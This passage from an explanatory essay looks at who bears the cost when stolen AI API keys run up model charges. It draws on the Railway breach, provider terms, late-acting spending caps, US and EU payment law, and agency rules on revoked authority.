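*Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)*, a post on Google's developer forum, claims that Google confirmed the unauthorized use and still refused a refund. These few cases show that the outcome is hard to predict, even when customers describe similar events. Because customers chose to publicize them, they can't be used to estimate how often Google refunds victims.

A theft from Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, allows a better comparison because it involved several providers. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that attackers used a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build system to reach the AI keys that customers had stored there. The attackers ran up about $740,000 in model charges on the stolen keys. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, AWS and Google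 were refunding the charges, OpenAI was deciding case by case and Anthropic was still in talks. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through a single account, refused to give refunds. Railway agreed to cover any charges the providers did not refund.

OpenRouter's refusal to give a refund is easier to understand because it resells other companies' models. A company that runs its own models loses only the cost of computing when it forgives a charge. A reseller presumably still owes the model's developer for each request, so it would have to pay for the refund in cash unless the developer also forgave the charge.

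### Spending caps that stop late

Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* points out that a budget alert, unlike a quota, only sends a message. That doesn't help an owner who is asleep, and even a cap meant to block requests may act too late.

Highload's *Прокинувся в боргах* describes how Jesse Davis, an Australian developer, woke to a bill for $18,391 despite having set a budget of $7 and a hard cap of $1,400. An old web app of his was still online with his key inside it. A stranger ran up the bill without stealing the key, by sending the app more than 60,000 requests, which it passed on at Davis's expense. The requests cost about 31 cents each on average, far more than the one cent assumed in the earlier cost example.

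Google also raised Davis's account limit during the attack. The limit was $2,000, but once spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to a tier that allows between $20,000 and $100,000. Automatic increases keep a growing business's product running when usage jumps, but they also let a thief raise the victim's limit by spending quickly. Davis needed several days to reach a human at Google, which then cancelled the bill.

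In November 2026 Google made a new kind of spending cap generally available. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) explains that the cap pauses new use of a service in a project once the project reaches its monthly budget, without deleting anything. It covers the Gemini API and three other services. Google takes some time to enforce the cap and bills the customer for anything used in the meantime.

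As with slow revocation, the cost of the delay depends on how fast the thief spends. If the delay were ten minutes, a thief spending at METR's average rate would exceed the cap by about $200, and one spending at the rate Danan described, $1,000 a minute, would exceed it by $10,000. A cap therefore works much better against slow theft than fast theft, and the customer pays for a delay that only Google can shorten. This is hard to defend, because a customer who sets a cap has told Google in advance when to stop. Google could reasonably bear the cost of stopping late.

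Prepaying can set a firmer limit on spending. If an account holds $100 of prepaid credit and automatic refills are off, a thief can spend little more than $100. Turning on automatic refills removes this protection, and some victims of the OpenCode breach had done so.

### What the providers' terms promise

In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and AWS all made the customer responsible for use of its account. The table compares these terms with each company's response to the Railway theft, as iTnews reported it. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

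| Provider | Who is liable for unauthorized use | Does notice end liability? | Refund under the terms | Response to the Railway theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The customer, for all activity under its account | No such rule | Payments generally non-refundable | Case by case |
| Anthropic | The customer, for the fees its account incurs | No such rule | Prepaid credits generally non-refundable | In talks |
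| Google Cloud | The customer, for any use of its account | No such rule | At Google's discretion | Refunding |
| AWS | The customer, whether or not it authorized the activity, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it | No such rule | No general right; AWS considers requests | Refunding |

Google Cloud's terms require customers to report unauthorized use promptly, but reporting it does not release them from later charges. A customer who reports a theft within a minute has the same contractual position as one who reports it after a month, though the faster one will have a smaller bill and perhaps a better chance of Google waiving some of it as a favor.

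AWS's exception for its own breaches could help a customer after a slow revocation, but the customer would have to identify a promise that AWS broke, and the agreement does not appear to include one about revocation speed. A Google customer might have had a better argument while Google still stated in the deletion dialog that a deleted key could no longer be used, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat that statement as part of the contract.

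Paying by credit card doesn't solve the problem either. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use of the card, but the thief used the API key, not the card. The provider made the charge, and it can argue that the customer agreed to pay for all use of the account.

There is a reasonable case for making the customer pay for use of a stolen key. The customer chooses where to store the key, who can use it and which restrictions to set, and the provider can't see most of this. If the provider refunded every claim, a customer could also run an expensive job, keep the results and falsely report the key stolen. But providers can see sudden changes in use sooner than their customers can, and they decide how quickly a cap or deletion takes effect. If the customer pays in every case, the provider has little financial reason to detect misuse sooner or make caps and deletions take effect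 faster.

### How payment law divides the loss

Lawmakers have written detailed rules for who pays when someone uses a stolen bank card or password. Three sets of these rules are useful comparisons for stolen keys, although none covers charges for API use. Regulation E applies to electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, applies mainly to transfers between businesses, such as wire payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) applies to most electronic payments in the EU.

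| Rules | What the customer bears before notice | What the customer bears after notice | What they reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Up to $50 after a report within two business days of learning of the theft; up to $500 after a later report; possibly everything taken more than 60 days after a statement showing an unreported theft | Nothing | Fast reports and reading statements |
| Article 4A | Everything, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, unless the customer proves that the thief did not get in through its own people or systems | Usually nothing, once the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on an instruction to refuse payments | Sound security by both parties |
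| PSD2 | Up to €50, or everything if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | Nothing, unless the customer acted fraudulently | Fast reports and basic care |

Suppose a thief takes $400 a day for ten days with an American's stolen debit card, and the owner knows on the first day that the card is gone. Under Regulation E, the owner owes $50 if they report the theft the next day. If they wait until the tenth day, they owe up to $500 and the bank bears at least $3,500. These limits apply even if the owner wrote the PIN on the card. Because banks bear most of the losses from fraud they miss, the regulation gives them a strong reason to detect it themselves.

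A flat $50 liability limit would suit API keys poorly. Many customers are companies, and a company that risked only $50 would have little reason to keep its keys out of public code. A claim of stolen model use is also harder to verify than a claim of stolen payment, because a customer who lies about the theft can secretly keep the output. Regulation E's treatment of notice would fit better, because the owner has done what it can once it reports the theft, and only the issuer can make its servers reject the key.

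PSD2 also gives banks duties that would suit API key providers. A bank must give customers a way to report a theft at any time, and it must prevent all further use once they do. A customer who has no suitable way to report a theft does not bear the resulting loss, unless they acted fraudulently. Davis faced a similar problem, spending days trying to reach a person at Google. However, business customers can agree to give up much of PSD2's protection, and API providers would probably ask theirs to do the same.

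Article 4A is the closest match, because it assumes two businesses that can both take precautions. Liability under it depends mainly on whether the bank offered reasonable security. A customer that refuses a sound procedure and insists in writing on a weaker one generally bears the loss. A rule for API keys could work the same way. A customer that declined a hard spending cap would pay for what a thief spent beyond it. If the provider offered no cap, as with METR's key, the provider would bear the excess.

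Article 4A also limits what a business loses by reporting a theft late. If the bank owes a refund, a customer that takes longer than a reasonable time to report, capped at 90 days, loses only the interest. After a year, it generally loses the refund as well. This encourages businesses to check their statements regularly without ruining a company that misses one entry.

### An agent whose authority has ended

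A stolen key can also leave its owner with obligations to people other than the issuer, for example if someone uses it to order goods. Under a long-standing rule of agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, ending an agent's authority does not by itself end the agent's *apparent authority*. The principal (the person or company the agent acts for) may stay bound as long as something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

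In *Summers v Solomon*, an English case of 1857, the owner of a jewelry shop had regularly paid for goods that his manager ordered from a supplier. The manager left the job, ordered more jewelry in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager had left. He could have prevented the loss by writing to the supplier, who had no reason to ask whether the manager still worked there.

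Suppose a company has used an AI agent to order parts from one supplier for six months. At 9:00 the company revokes the agent's credentials after finding that it has been ordering the wrong things. At 9:05 the supplier receives a $30,000 order from the agent, accepts it by relying on an approval the supplier saved at 8:55, and ships the parts. The company may well have to pay. If it had told the supplier about the revocation at 9:01, the supplier could hardly claim that it still believed the agent had permission.

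What counts as telling the supplier is less clear when the message goes from one computer to another. A supplier whose server acknowledged a revocation notice would have trouble denying that it knew, even if its ordering system never received the notice. A supplier that skipped an available check might also struggle to show that its belief was reasonable, particularly for a large order. The case for binding the company is strongest if the supplier had no practical way to learn of the revocation.

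Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a notice to an organization takes effect for a transaction when it reaches the person handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organization had exercised due diligence. A similar rule could give an issuer a reasonable time to disable a key on its servers after a customer deletes it. Google's service account keys stop working about five seconds after deletion, which suggests that an issuer exercising due diligence would not need 23 minutes.

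The rule protects third parties less well against a thief because, unlike the shop owner's manager, the thief never had any authority from the owner. A third party would have to rely on something the owner did, such as leaving the key in public after learning that people were misusing it. Model providers avoid this uncertainty by making customers agree in advance to pay for all use of their accounts.

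An AI agent also differs from the shop manager because it is not a legal person. American agency law traditionally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court might regard the order at 9:05 as the company's own act and reach the same result for a different reason. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also points out that current technical standards can show that a system authorized an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. It proposes registering each agent to an identified person or company. A supplier would then at least know whom to ask and bill, although the register would need to be as current as any other revocation list.

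### Twenty minutes after a prompt report

A case where the key keeps working after the owner deletes it shows the effect of each way of dividing the loss most clearly. Suppose a thief starts using a stolen API key at 12:00 and spends $100 a minute. The owner notices at 12:30, deletes the key at once and reports the theft, but the deletion spreads slowly and the key works until 12:50. The thief spends $3,000 before the report and $2,000 after it.

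| Who bears the loss | Owner pays | Issuer pays | Does the owner save by detecting theft sooner? | Does the issuer save by deleting keys faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key's owner | $5,000 | $0 | Yes | No |
| The issuer | $0 | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| Whoever caused each delay | $3,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |

Making the owner pay for everything is simple and close to what the providers' terms require now. But the owner can't prevent the last $2,000 of use, which happens after the key is deleted, except by turning off the whole service, if the issuer allows that. If the issuer sees 1,000 thefts like this a year, use after deletion costs its customers $2 million. Suppose the issuer could spend $500,000 a year to make deleted keys stop working within one minute. Customers would save $1.9 million, but the issuer would gain only goodwill. Customers could in principle move to a faster issuer,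 but few issuers publish their delays.

If the issuer pays for everything, it will fix the delay, but owners will take less care. Suppose an alert service costs an owner $200 a year and would have revealed the theft after five minutes instead of 30, saving $2,500. With a 10% chance of such a theft each year, the service is worth $250 a year to whoever bears the loss. An owner who can send the bill to the issuer has less reason to buy it, though still some, since a thief may also take data or use up a quota that the owner's products need.

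If the owner and the issuer each bear the losses caused by their own delays, both have a reason to act quickly. This rule is easy to apply to charges made after the owner reports the theft. The issuer knows when the owner deleted the key and when each later request arrived, so it can leave those requests off the bill without anyone having to prove negligence. The issuer also loses less than the owner would have, because forgiving $2,000 of model use costs it only the computing.

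An owner could abuse this by deleting a key and then using it for free for 20 minutes. The issuer can still charge for requests that come from the owner's own systems, and investigate customers who delete keys unusually often. It can also remove most of the opportunity by making deletion faster, which the rule is meant to encourage.

The charges from the half hour before the report are harder to divide fairly. The owner was slow to notice, but the issuer could see the spending as it happened. If an owner's bill goes from $180 a month to tens of thousands of dollars a day, it seems odd to blame the delay entirely on the owner. A spending cap would divide the charges more clearly than an argument about who should have noticed first. If the owner in the example had set a limit of $1,000, it would pay $1,000 and the issuer would pay $4,000, including whatever the thief spent while the issuer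 was slow to enforce the limit. An owner who chose not to set a limit would pay the full $3,000.

A supplier can also cause a delay. If the thief had taken the key from a hosting company that waited three days to tell its customers, the owner could not have reported the theft any sooner. The hosting company should pay for the key's use during those three days. Railway voluntarily accepted a similar cost when it promised to cover what the providers would not refund, but a smaller supplier might not have $740,000, and its contract may limit what it owes.

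These calculations cover only the bill. If the thief uses the 20 minutes to copy a customer database, cancelling $2,000 of charges does little for the owner. Providers' terms commonly limit damages to about what the customer paid over the previous year, which for a company spending $180 a month is $2,160. Removing the limit would make issuers responsible for losses they cannot estimate, because they usually don't know what a key protects. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability, under which a company that deploys an agent would pay for any harm the agent causes even if the company was careful, would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to control or insure the risk. Issuers facing unlimited liability might similarly raise prices for everyone or turn away the customers with the most valuable data.
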